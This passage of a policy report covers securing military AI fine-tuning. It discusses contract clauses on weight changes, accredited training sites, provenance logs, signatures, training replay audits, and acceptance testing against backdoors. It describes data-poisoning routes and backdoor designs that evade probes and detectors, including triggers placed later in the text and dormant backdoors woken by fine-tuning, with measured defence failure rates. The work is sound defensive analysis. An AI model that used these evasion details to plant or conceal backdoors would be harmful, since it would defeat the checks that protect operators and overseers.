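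A contract should cite only sections that became law, because a committee's proposals can change or be dropped before the final act. It should also give the year, because the same section number can cover different subjects in different years. In the Senate committee's 2027 bill, for example, Sections 1512 and 1513 are about nuclear missiles.

### Who may change the weights

The government fears that a supplier could change or withdraw a model in the middle of a war. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs it to behave as it did in testing. If the supplier can update it at will, its behavior might change because of a new company policy, pressure from employees or an engineering mistake. NSPM-11 criticizes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and calls for a supply chain that nobody can cut during a conflict. Another argument is that elected leaders, rather than an unelected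 company, should have the final say over how the armed forces use a lawful tool.

Developers have the opposite fear, because they can't see what happens to the weights once a government office or another contractor holds them. A small amount of tuning can remove safety training, sometimes by accident, and the public may still blame the original developer when the altered model fails. The developer also can't repair faults or investigate accidents involving a version it has never seen. Each additional copy of the weights also increases the risk of theft.

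A contract can largely address both concerns by making it difficult for either side to change a model secretly. The government would approve every change to a model in service. The developer would receive notice whenever anyone else changed the model's weights, along with a fingerprint of the new version and the results of an unclassified safety test, but no secret training data. The developer could not veto changes, and in exchange the government would accept responsibility for the changes it made and stop using the developer's name for the altered version.

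None of the reporting bills would do this. The reporting section of Gillibrand's June bill would require contractors to give information to the Pentagon, which would pass it on to Congress, but it would not require the government to send information back to contractors.

Notice would not satisfy a developer that wants to prevent certain uses. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons restricted what the military could do with Claude, and notice of a forbidden use would not stop it. The two sides have to settle such limits before they sign. A developer should be free to refuse a sale if they cannot agree, but if it could change the model after delivery, commanders would face the uncertainty that the government objects to.

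Filters are harder to regulate than weights. OpenAI, for example, keeps control of its filters after deployment, and a new filter could block a whole class of requests without changing the weights. The company might consider that routine maintenance, while an official could reasonably consider it a material modification under NSPM-11. A contract could let the company write the filters but require government approval before an update takes effect. It would need an exception for urgent security fixes, which the company could install immediately and report within a day.

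### Five ways to impose the requirement

| Route | Whom it would bind | How soon it could apply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Every contractor it names, under any kind of agreement | After Congress acts and, usually, after new regulations | Slow to amend when training methods change |
| DFARS clause under Section 1513 | Contractors whose contracts contain it | Probably years | Misses other transactions unless officials add it to them |
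| Term in one programme's contract | That contractor | The next contract | Depends on the office's expertise and bargaining power |
| Voluntary standard | Companies that adopt it | When someone has written it | Careless companies can ignore it |
| Free government computing | Nobody, though it may attract users | When there is capacity to spare | Companies with their own machines may decline |

A statute is the most durable choice, because a new Secretary can't drop it. But it shouldn't include technical details such as a limit in chip-hours, which could be out of date before the regulations were ready. Since the Pentagon can already act under Section 1513, Congress would need to add very little. Congress could add the place of training, and control over who can change a model there, to the section's list of security topics, and extend its definition of a covered entity to subcontractors.

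A DFARS clause would spare contractors from negotiating different terms with every office. It would also let small companies know what to prepare for before they bid. But the Pentagon normally has to publish such a rule and take comments on it, and contractors that objected to CMMC would probably object again.

A single programme can act much sooner. The office buying the drone model could specify in its next solicitation where the model must be trained, and every bidder would have to include the cost in its price. The risk is that 50 offices would write inconsistent terms, some of them useless. The intelligence agencies are trying to avoid a similar problem. Section 6602 of the fiscal 2026 act requires their chief information officer to develop model contract terms for AI on matters such as data rights and competition, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*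 (2025). The Pentagon could likewise publish a standard clause on where models are trained and let programmes adopt it before it becomes a regulation.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which published Banerjee and Aarne's report, favours a voluntary standard. The case for one is strongest now, while there is no accepted framework for protecting a model's integrity and a compulsory rule might lock in the wrong controls. Congress has already asked for something similar. According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. In the House, Representative Jackson of Texas offered an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* that would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance to AI contractors on insider threats and espionage.

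Contractors can skip voluntary guidance when a deadline is tight, which is when the Pentagon most needs them to follow it. But a contract can make a voluntary standard compulsory for a particular company by requiring compliance, so writing the standard first would still be useful.

Free computing would attract small companies mainly because the system would already have approval, since chips are a small part of the cost of fine-tuning. Section 1534 of the fiscal 2026 act takes a step toward providing such systems by creating a task force to develop AI "sandboxes", isolated computing environments in which the department can experiment with and develop AI. The section doesn't require contractors to use them.

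These routes work best in sequence. An office contracting for work that could cause serious harm could write the requirement into its own contract now, using a published template clause if one exists. The Pentagon could then turn the terms that work into a DFARS clause under Section 1513 and offer free space on approved systems to small firms that would otherwise drop out.

### The parts of a clause

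The wording in this table is a starting point for a drafter and comes from no existing contract.

| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | "Covered training" means any process that changes a model's weights or produces an adapter for the Department's use, if the Department has graded the data or the potential harm moderate or high. |
| Place | The Contractor shall perform covered training only on the system named in this contract, under an authorization to operate that includes training. |
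| Subcontractors | The Contractor shall include this clause in any subcontract that lets another party change the training data, scoring programs, training software or weights. |
| Change approval | The Contractor shall not deliver or install a changed model, adapter, standing instruction or filter without written approval from the official named in this contract. |
| Records | The Contractor shall keep a provenance record and access logs for as long as the Department uses the model, and for three years afterwards. |
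| Inspection | The Department may inspect the system, data, logs and training settings at any time. |
| Waivers | An official outside the programme may waive the required place of training for up to one year, in writing, and shall name the protections that replace it. |
| Remedy | If the Contractor breaches this clause, the Department may reject the model and require the Contractor to retrain it at the Contractor's expense. |

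The scope has to cover work done before the contract. A company could tune a targeting model on its own machines in March, win the contract in June, and offer the tuned model as an existing commercial product. The clause should therefore require bidders to declare any earlier tuning for a military task. The office could then have the winner redo the tuning on the accredited system, starting from the original base model. Repeating the training would take hours or days for a job the size of the analysis model.

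The clause should also require the contractor to name its base model before training begins, so that the government can first decide whether the model is allowed. Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 act bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, and from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more generally, with case-by-case waivers. Some of the best open models are Chinese, and a contractor might not think of a heavily tuned version as foreign.

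The clause specifies that training must take place on a system authorized for training, so approval to run models is not enough. For reinforcement learning, it should also require contractors to generate and score attempts on the same system that updates the weights. It should prohibit moving unfinished weights to another machine overnight and returning them in the morning.

The requirement should apply to any subcontractor that can change the model. The existing DFARS safeguarding clause passes down mainly to subcontractors that handle protected information, so it might not cover a firm that labels public photographs, even though that firm could poison the data. Making every freelance labeller work in a secure facility may be impractical. For suppliers like these, the contract could instead require vetting, a record of who supplied each label, and a check by the main contractor before the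 data enters the system. Volunteers who maintain free software have signed no contract, so the contractor has to take responsibility for the versions it brings in.

A workable arrangement has two approvals, one before training and one after, because a training run changes the weights thousands of times and an official can't approve each change. Before training, the official approves a plan naming the base model, data, scoring programs and staff with write access. Afterwards, the official approves one finished version, identified by its fingerprint. A contractor that wants to change the data partway through needs a revised plan. A deadline for the official's answer, perhaps five working days, would keep approval from causing hidden delays.

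The other requirements can't be enforced without records and inspections. Inspectors can't tell from a model's weights where it was trained, so the training log has to show that a run on the named system produced the weights file with the stated fingerprint. The organisation that keeps the log should send it directly to the government. Inspectors also need access to subcontractors' records, and the main contractor has to secure that access in advance.

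The requirement needs a waiver for emergencies. If an enemy starts disguising its vehicles in a new way, troops may need an updated drone model within days, even if the accredited system is down for repairs. Under a waiver, the contractor could train the update elsewhere under observation, with two people approving every change to the data. It should then repeat the training on the accredited system within, say, 30 days. An official who grants the same programme a third or fourth waiver should have to explain to a superior why the normal process keeps failing.

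Retraining alone is too weak a remedy for a breach, since the computing for a fine-tuning job is cheap. Withholding part of the payment until the government has the logs and provenance record would give the contractor a reason to keep them properly from the beginning. A company that knowingly certifies a false place of training to get paid could owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties, under the False Claims Act. The office also needs the right to keep using the previous version of the model while the contractor retrains the new one. Otherwise, the penalty for a breach would fall mainly on the troops waiting for the new model.

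## Running a fine-tuning job inside the facility

Suppose the contract for the drone recognition model requires training in an IL5 cloud. The contractor fine-tunes an open image-recognition model with 300 million weights on 10,000 frames of controlled imagery. The training may take less than an hour. Most of the work is making sure that only approved files go into the run and that the weights the military installs are the ones the run produced.

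| Step | Who checks | What they check | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model arrives | Contractor's security officer | The file matches the developer's signature | Two downloads in a row fail | Stop and contact the developer by another route |
| Data arrives | Government data custodian | Every frame has a source and a signature | Missing sources, or frames the supplier didn't list | Quarantine the whole delivery |
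| Code freezes | An engineer who didn't write it | Every package and setting is on the approved list | An item nobody can explain | Remove it before any run |
| Run approval | Contractor's training lead and a government official | The files on the system match the plan | Any mismatch | Don't start the run |
| Recording | Cloud company | Log entries keep arriving | A gap | Pause, then restart from the last verified checkpoint |
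| Checkpoints | Cloud company | Each file is unchanged before a restart | A mismatch, or a sudden jump in error | Abandon the run and investigate |
| Release | Government official | The file is the version that passed testing | Any mismatch | Refuse the file |

Official guidance covers most of these steps, but only as advice. The fullest source is the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and three allied governments. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors to review the NSA document. A programme office that wants a contractor to follow the guidance has to put it in the contract.

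The official guidance that best fits the drone job is a draft outline from NIST (2026) of security controls for fine-tuning predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast. NIST planned to publish a full draft by June 2026, but in late October its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had the January outline. (The title changed after a September executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) The outline covers systems whose failure would do moderate harm, so an office would need to add controls for a targeting model.

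### What hashes and signatures prove

A file's digital fingerprint is a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one pixel in one frame unpredictably changes about half of those bits. The chance that an altered file happens to have the same hash as the original is about 1 in 10^77, and nobody knows how to construct a match on purpose.

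Checking a file's hash is useful only to someone who has a trustworthy copy of the original hash. A digital signature solves this problem. The signer keeps a private key secret and makes a public key available to anyone. Software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. A certificate from a trusted authority ties the public key to a named person or organisation.

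The NSA recommends that all data used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning be signed with methods that a future quantum computer could not break. Quantum resistance matters for a model in service for many years, because someone who could forge an old signature could pass off an altered file as the original.

Neither a hash nor a signature shows that a file was clean to begin with. If a labeller marks 100 tanks as "not a tank" and then signs the data set, the signature is valid, although investigators can use it to identify whose key signed the false labels. In March 2026, New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ), the NSA and agencies from six other countries issued *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which warns that a hash check compares data with its source and can't reveal changes made before publication.

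### Bringing in the base model and the data

The base model should arrive on an isolated machine, separate from the training system. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when the file is opened. NCSC-NZ cites 2025 research that found such files still reaching popular sharing sites without triggering their security checks. It recommends formats that hold only weights, which keep out hidden programs but not backdoors in the weights.

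A hash mismatch often has an innocent cause, such as an interrupted download, so the security officer can try the download once more. If the hashes still don't match, the officer should contact the developer using details obtained somewhere other than the download site. The NSA also suggests asking the developer to certify that the model contains no known compromised data. A developer who never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign that, so the office should ask what checks the developer ran.

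The imagery comes from military units, but the contractor may want public photographs to fill gaps. Many public image collections are lists of web links, and some of the linked domains have expired. Anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the pictures at those links. The NSA reports that buying enough domains to poison a collection typically costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 in one case. If the collection's curator recorded a hash for each picture, the contractor's software can discard any that have changed. The custodian should refuse collections without hashes.

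Cleared staff then label the frames inside the system. As the NSA advises, whoever changes a frame or label signs the new version, and the system stores permanent crops and rotations as new entries beside the original. A reviewer can then trace any training image back to its original frame. If each frame changes three times, the record has 40,000 entries, which is small for a database.

Mixing in more clean examples barely hindered the poisoning attacks that Souly and colleagues tested on language models. This later evidence doesn't fit the NSA's suggestion to outnumber poisoned examples with clean data so that the model "forgets" them. Image classifiers may respond differently, but a custodian shouldn't accept doubtful frames just because the rest of the set is large.

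### Freezing the code and approving the run

Before the run, the contractor locks the versions of the training program and every package it loads, along with every setting. NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter how a predictive model behaves. A larger step size can also reduce the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. An engineer could make that change by editing one number, so the settings file needs the same control as the code.

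The run plan lists the hashes of the base model, data, code and settings, along with the staff with write access. The contractor's training lead and a government official both sign it. The launch program recalculates the hashes and does not start the job if any of them differ. If a signed data store fails its check, the NSA advises aborting the training and auditing the whole store. Staff under deadline will be tempted to re-sign the changed data and continue, so the launch program should require a new approval before they can.

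A second signature adds little if the second person can't tell what they are approving. Nobody can review 10,000 frames and several large software packages in an afternoon. The official should see a list of what has changed since the last approved plan, perhaps 40 relabelled frames and one new package version, and ask about each change. One of the signatures should come from outside the company, because two people who report to the same manager may both give in to the same pressure.

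### Keeping a record while the weights change

The hash of the weights changes at every training step. If the model trains on 50 frames at a time and goes through the full set 30 times, the run has 6,000 steps. Nobody knows in advance what the hash should be after, say, step 3,412, so a hash taken then records what the weights were but can't show that they were correct.

One answer is to save everything. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording some or all of the weights, data, settings and random seeds at every step, but expect storage to become a bottleneck. The drone model's 300 million weights take 1.2 gigabytes at four bytes each. Common training software also keeps two running averages for every weight, which brings the total to 3.6 gigabytes. Saving all of this at each of the 6,000 steps would take about 22 terabytes, and saving it every 100 steps would take 216 gigabytes. For a model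 with 70 billion weights, saving every step of a run this long would take about 5,000 terabytes.

A useful checkpoint has to include more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the running averages, the state of the random-number generator, and the current positions in the data and the step-size schedule. Without these, an auditor who restarts from the checkpoint may get different weights even if nobody tampered with the run.

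Checkpoints belong on write-once storage, which prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting a file until a set date. The storage service should hash each checkpoint when it arrives and send the hash to the log. If someone later swaps a checkpoint, the hash check before the next restart will fail. Write-once storage doesn't protect against someone altering the weights in the computer's memory before the software saves them.

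The log needs similar protection from the people who run the machines. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry would change every later hash. An administrator who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the system sends the newest hash every minute to a computer run by a different organisation. The administrator could still switch the log off, but the other organisation would notice that the hashes had stopped and could have the job paused.

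Several research systems apply these ideas to AI training. In *Atlas* (2025), the signed record for each stage contains the hash of the record for the stage before, which links the delivered model to its original data. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a provenance record should contain:

- versions and hashes of the data
- the training code and the packages it used
- settings and random seeds
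- the type of chip and its supporting software
- start and end times, and hashes of the log and the finished files

In *AIBoMGen* (2026), an engineer submits a job, and the platform runs it and signs a record of the run. This is safer than letting the engineer sign, because an engineer who altered the weights could also write a false record. The platform's operators then need oversight, since they control the signing key.

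### What repeating the run adds

Repeating a training run usually gives a slightly different result because of rounding, so an inspector can't check the run by comparing hashes. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A training chip adds millions of numbers in parallel, and another type of chip may add them in a different order. The differences carry over into later steps, and even the smallest difference in the final model changes its hash.

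*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to make training repeatable. Many training programs have a deterministic mode, which gives the same result each time on the same machine. Getting identical results on different types of chip is harder. To do this, the team wrote software that fixes the order of every sum, which slows training somewhat, and used it to train a model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can repeat a single step of that training on ordinary hardware and check that every bit matches.

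For the drone model, deterministic mode on one type of chip should be enough. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. If the drone model divides each frame into 1,000 patches, 30 passes through 10,000 frames come to 3 × 10^8 patches. Training takes 6 × (3 × 10^8 weights) × (3 × 10^8 patches), or 5.4 × 10^17 operations. One chip would finish in about 23 minutes at the optimistic speed and an hour at a slower one.

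A government team could therefore repeat the entire run. If the final hashes match, the delivered weights are what the approved files produce. The comparison would detect an engineer's manual edits to the weights or a swapped checkpoint, but not false labels or a malicious package in the approved files, because both runs would use those files.

Repeating a large job in full costs too much, so auditors have to choose which steps to check. They should choose at random, after the contractor has sealed its records. *ReplayAudit* calculates that checking 10 of 200 steps has a 5 per cent chance of finding a single bad step and a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten. A backdoor may need only a few dozen examples, which an attacker might fit into three steps. Checking ten steps would then have about a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one of the three. Replaying every step from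 the last checkpoint up to each chosen one covers more of the run but costs more.

Xia and colleagues try to improve the odds of catching tampering by checking steps where the model's error or weights changed unusually. In their tests, the most suspicious steps included 9 of the 15 with an altered step size, but only 1 of the 15 with a skipped update. Their method cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in two cases and raised it by 38 per cent in another. They exclude poisoned data that the contractor properly recorded, since repeating the training would reproduce its effect.

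A different method could help after delivery. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine quick measurements of a model's behaviour with occasional repeated steps. They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Their records can also be used to check whether a run used a particular piece of data. If the office learned a year later that a supplier had sent false images, it could find out which models had trained on them.

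### Releasing the weights

Engineers often have to convert a model before it will run on a drone's small computer, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits. Conversion changes the file's hash. If the contractor converts the model after the government has tested it, the file on the drone no longer matches the hash that the testers approved. The contractor should convert the model inside the facility, before the acceptance tests, so that the testers examine the same file the drones will use.

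Once the model passes, the government official signs that file and adds its hash to a register of approved versions, which NCSC-NZ also recommends. The signing key should stay in a tamper-resistant device that takes two people to operate. Each drone checks the signature when it starts and won't load a file without a valid one. For models on servers, Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating the check periodically while the model is in use, ideally through a hardware channel that the server's software can't interfere with.

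Staff then keep the approved files, logs and checkpoints for as long as the contract requires, and securely delete other copies from the training system before anyone reuses the drives. An attacker could easily swap in an abandoned trial version later, because it looks and behaves much like the approved one.

### Weights trained on secrets

Releasing the analysis model raises a further problem because it trains on secret reports. The NSA advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input data. The weights need at least that protection, since anyone who holds them can produce the output.

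A language model can repeat its training text because training makes that text more probable. Suppose a secret sentence is 20 fragments long. If the model gives each correct fragment a probability of 50 per cent, it will produce the whole sentence about once in a million attempts. If training raises that probability to 99 per cent, a user who types the right opening words will get the sentence 82 per cent of the time. Developers can train the model to refuse such requests, but refusals fail often enough that they can't replace a clearance check.

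A model can also reveal information about its training data without reproducing it. NCSC-NZ describes attacks that establish whether a particular item was in the training set. For a military model, that alone could reveal which village a drone had been watching. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone can also experiment on the model's weights for as long as they like. The contractor should therefore leave imagery that the model doesn't need out of the training set.

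Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the finished model, usually by adding random noise during training. With a privacy setting of ε, adding or removing one report from the training data can make any given result at most e^ε times as likely, or about 2.7 times when ε is 1. The NSA says that stronger privacy can make a model less accurate. Because the guarantee applies to a single report, it is much weaker for a fact that appears in 50 reports. An official is unlikely to declassify a model based on this guarantee.

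Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst quoted by German, described the dilemma agencies face with AI: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." Agencies have three ways to keep secrets separate.

| Choice | How it separates secrets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Each group of cleared users has its own model | Training, testing and storing every model |
| Separate adapters | Users share an unclassified base model, and software loads the adapter they may use | A software mistake can load the wrong adapter |
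| Retrieval | The model reads documents the user may see and doesn't train on them | The model learns no lasting skill from the documents |

Separate models protect best against leaks between groups, but the number needed grows quickly. Five secret programmes have 31 possible combinations, and an analyst cleared for three of them might want one model that knows all three. Adapters need less storage. One for the analysis model might take about 1 gigabyte, compared with 140 for the full weights. However, a model made by merging three adapters needs the protections required for all three, and Li and colleagues found that a backdoor in one adapter can survive the merger.

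Retrieval should be the default when users need facts, because staff can withdraw a document or a person's access the same day. Training is easier to justify when the model has to learn a skill, such as interpreting an unusual kind of radar image. Even then, the contractor may be able to teach the skill with unclassified or invented examples and keep classified facts in the retrieval library.

### Ways the procedure breaks down

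The most likely failure is that people work around the system because it is slow. One official told Vincent that staff had to run their work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. Neither that official nor the one who worked faster on a home computer was talking about training or about taking protected data home. But an engineer who has waited three days for a chip and could rent one commercially in five minutes is also tempted to work around the system.

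Stricter rules alone won't remove the temptation to work outside the facility. The office can reduce it by signing only weights that came from an approved run, so that no model trained elsewhere can reach a drone. It can also set aside a few chips for short experiments, so that engineers wait only minutes to run them. An engineer might still take data out to test an idea and then repeat the successful version inside. That would leak imagery, though it would not put unapproved weights on a drone.

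Engineers might also bring in unapproved software, for example by copying a missing package from a laptop after a job fails. The package may be genuine, but NCSC-NZ mentions a 2024 case in which people who installed a compromised AI library unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining software with it. The launch program should reject any package outside the frozen list. To keep engineers from constantly asking for exceptions, the facility can stock several hundred common packages in advance and promise to review new ones within a day or two.

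Shared accounts also hide who made a change. If six engineers all log in as "trainer", even a perfect log can't show which of them changed 100 labels at 2 a.m. NIST suggests that organisations consider separate identities for automated systems as well as people, with access only to the data and files each one needs. The program that trains the drone model, for example, needs to read the frames but never to change them. An AI coding agent should have its own account, so that investigators can tell its edits from those of the engineer who was using it.

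The hardest failure to prevent comes after the model is delivered. Suppose an enemy starts covering its tanks with a new kind of netting, the model stops recognising them, and a field engineer fine-tunes it overnight on 200 new images. The new weights may work well, but nobody has checked the data, and the drone will reject the unsigned file. A commander with troops at risk will then want to switch off the signature check, but if the check can be switched off, an attacker can do it too.

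The office can reduce that pressure by preparing a fast route for urgent updates. The unit sends the 200 images to the facility, where staff label them, train the model and run a shortened set of tests. With a training run of under an hour, they might return a signed update within a day if the approvers are on call. The office should rehearse this before the drones deploy, including the case where the main facility is unavailable and the contractor has to train under a waiver.

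## Testing the finished model before accepting it

Current tests cannot reliably find a backdoor in a finished model. They find many backdoors when the testers know roughly what to look for, but they do much worse when the testers don't. If the tests were reliable, it would matter much less where the contractor had trained the model. The government could let contractors use any machines and reject the models that failed. That would cost less than accrediting training systems, and it would also catch problems that an accredited system lets through, such as data that someone poisoned before delivery.

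### Testing from outside

In black-box testing, a tester gives the model inputs and examines its answers without looking inside it. Anyone who can use the model can do this, but Banerjee and Aarne think it is unlikely to uncover even a basic backdoor.

A model has too many possible inputs for testers to try them all, so they may miss a backdoor's trigger. If the trigger appears in one of every billion inputs that a tester might pick at random, the chance that a million random tests include it is 1 − (1 − 10^−9)^1,000,000, or about 0.1 per cent. A 95 per cent chance would take about 3 billion tests, or 35 days of continuous work at 1,000 tests a second.

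One in a billion is also a generous assumption. If the trigger is a five-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^20 possibilities, and the same search would take nearly ten billion years to find a trigger the attacker already knows.

Testers are more likely to set off a backdoor if they can guess its trigger phrase, even approximately. In one of the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, a phrase similar to the trigger set off the backdoor about 7 per cent of the time. If each similar phrase had an independent 7 per cent chance, trying 100 of them would almost certainly expose that backdoor. But the tester would first need some idea of the phrase, and an attacker can train the model to respond only to the exact wording.

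### Testing from inside

A tester who has the weights can also look inside the model, which is called white-box testing. The tester can search the weights for unusual patterns, or run the model and study its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Banerjee and Aarne say that these methods can often detect backdoors that outside tests miss, and cite 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on catching backdoored "sleeper agents" with simple probes.

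A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. To build a basic one, the tester averages the activations for inputs that set off the backdoor, averages them for normal inputs, and subtracts the second average from the first to get a direction, v. For a new input with activations a, the probe calculates the score v·a, and a high score suggests that the backdoor is active.

The fullest published test of this comes from TrojAI, a programme run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes probes on 40 language models with planted backdoors. The researchers measured the chance that a probe would score an input that triggered the backdoor higher than one that did not, where guessing would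 give 50 per cent. Using the best layer of each model, the median was 99.3 per cent and the mean was 93.5 per cent.

The results depended heavily on how the backdoor was trained. The average was 99.8 per cent when the attacker's response always came straight after the trigger, but 86.5 per cent when it could come anywhere later in the text. An attacker who knew this could choose the second, harder version.

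The testers had also built each probe from examples containing the actual trigger, which a buyer would not have. A probe can respond only to an input that sets off the backdoor, so it adds nothing to an acceptance test that never includes the trigger and is better suited to monitoring a model in use.

Reese and colleagues also tried a method that needs no examples of the trigger during training. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into thousands of separate features, to look for a feature that corresponded to a backdoor. They compared one clean question-answering model with one that had a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". The two models' features differed, but they differed on harmless inputs too, so the researchers could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor. The experiment used only one pair of models, so it doesn't rule the method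 out.

### What TrojAI found

TrojAI began in 2020 as a series of contests. The test teams trained clean and backdoored models and gave some to the research teams for practice. The test teams ran the research teams' detectors on models the researchers had never seen, and IARPA posted the results on a public leaderboard. The contests started with image classifiers and included language models by 2024.

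Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models when the tester has similar clean and backdoored models for comparison, but it works less well on larger models. Trigger inversion starts with a harmful behavior and searches for an input that causes it. For the drone model, software would start with a blank patch and adjust its pixels until the patch made the model miss tanks in many images. If a small patch is enough, the tester has found either a backdoor or a serious weakness.

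Trigger inversion takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. It can also produce pictures for a person to inspect. In a 2024 competition, one TrojAI team turned its reconstructed triggers into pictures, and 100 people tried to identify each from eight options. They recognised a clownfish 92 per cent of the time and a smiley face 82 per cent. For elephant skin and wood grain, two triggers that changed the texture of the whole image, they scored 5 per cent, worse than guessing. A person checking the drone model might therefore spot a painted symbol but miss a camouflage pattern. The competitors also knew 12 of the 16 triggers in advance, including all four mentioned here.

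In one of the language-model contests, four teams' detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly. The triggers were fixed phrases that worked more than 95 per cent of the time, and the teams had practised on models made in the same way. The report's summary says that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", but that summary is about models in general use, where a trigger could be an idea or the course of a conversation. The programme did not cover agents or models with more than about 7 billion weights.

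The test teams then ran the four perfect detectors on 12 language models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and the same change had barely lowered detectors' performance in an earlier question-answering contest. Still, an attacker might accept a less reliable backdoor to avoid detection, since a mark that hides six tanks out of ten would still be useful to an army.

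Detectors also tended to be tuned to the contest they were built for. Many were very sensitive to details such as the step size and the number of passes through the data, and a team that moved from images to language had to redo much of its work. A programme office should therefore ask whether a vendor has tested its detector on models like the one being delivered, because a high score on another kind of model is weak evidence.

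False alarms were a persistent problem because clean models also have accidental triggers. If most of the cows in a model's training images stand on grass, the model may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. TrojAI's researchers call such weaknesses natural trojans, and a detector can flag one as sabotage. Whether a fault in the drone model was deliberate matters more to an investigator than to the buyer. If a simple marking hides a tank from the model, the contractor has to fix it in either case.

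A backdoored model may be hard to fix. The programme tried filtering out triggered inputs, cleaning them, and retraining the model. Some of these methods reduced the threat, but none could guarantee that the backdoor was gone. If a test finds a backdoor, training again from a trusted base model and trusted data is safer than repairing the delivered weights.

### Government work since TrojAI

Reese and colleagues expect other programmes at IARPA and its Pentagon counterpart, DARPA, to continue the work. DARPA's SABER programme, for example, is meant to test battlefield AI by attacking it.

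The White House memorandum on national-security AI also ordered standard methods for testing, evaluating and verifying AI systems, including ways to check that high-security systems still conform after they enter service. The Pentagon, acting through the director of the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had until early October 2026 to submit the methods for review by two White House officials. The memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate", so a programme office can't count on a public standard to cite in a contract, and outsiders might not be able to tell whether the agencies met the deadline.

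The delay matters because the memorandum's other demands depend on these methods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Given TrojAI's results, a standard test would be most useful if it came with a statement of which kinds of backdoor it can detect, how often, and in models of what size.

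### Backdoors that wake after the test

A buyer who tests the base model thoroughly once and then checks only the contractor's changes could miss a backdoor. In two attacks published in 2026, the backdoor does nothing until somebody adapts the model.

Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, attacked a method of adaptation that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user trains a border of pixels that goes around every image and steers the model towards a new task. The backdoor works only when an image has both the border and the trigger. On one model, it succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time once the user had added a border. Without the border, the backdoored models behaved just like clean ones, even on images that contained the trigger, so a tester who knew the trigger and tried it on the base model would not have found the backdoor.

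The researchers tried six defences. Three look for a backdoor, and the other three try to remove it.

| Defence | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detection by trigger inversion | Judged all six backdoored models clean |
| ABS | Detection by stimulating parts of the network | Judged all six clean |
| MNTD | Detection by classifiers trained on other clean and backdoored models | Caught both versions of one model, but mostly missed the other four |
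| NAD | Removal by retraining | The attack still worked, 99 per cent of the time on one model |
| CLP | Removal | Removed the backdoor, but accuracy on the user's task fell from 78 to 52 per cent |
| D-BR | Removal | Left the backdoor in place, and accuracy fell to 14 per cent |

Yang and colleagues ran the three detectors on models with the border already attached, so testing too early does not fully explain the failures. But the attack works only if the attacker has a good idea of the user's task and the user follows the attacker's scheme for matching the model's labels to the new ones. The experiments were also limited to small image classifiers.

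In the other attack, fine-tuning itself activates the backdoor. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Dormant Backdoor*, simulated a user's fine-tuning while they planted the backdoor, and adjusted the model's weights so that the simulated training would activate it. They needed no access to the user's data. Across five sets of images, the trigger worked less than 1 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99 per cent afterwards. The rate remained at least 94 per cent when they changed the training method, step size or number of passes.

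The attack got past all seven defences that Li, Wang and colleagues tried. They explain that existing tools search for a backdoor that is already active, so the result is weak evidence of whether the same tools would catch the backdoor in the tuned model. The trigger was a faint pattern of altered pixels across the image, which an enemy would find much harder to put on a tank than a painted square.

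A base model can contain a backdoor that activates only when the model is fine-tuned, so approving the base model doesn't replace testing the tuned one. Accredited training doesn't solve the problem either, because fine-tuning such a model on clean data in an approved facility would still activate the backdoor.

### An order of tests for a delivery

A programme office with limited time should start with the tests that are quickest to run and easiest to interpret. One possible order for the drone recognition model follows.

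| Test | What the testers do | What it could find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Run the delivered model, the base model and a trusted reference model on the same images | Lost abilities and unexplained changes | Ordinary images won't contain a rare trigger |
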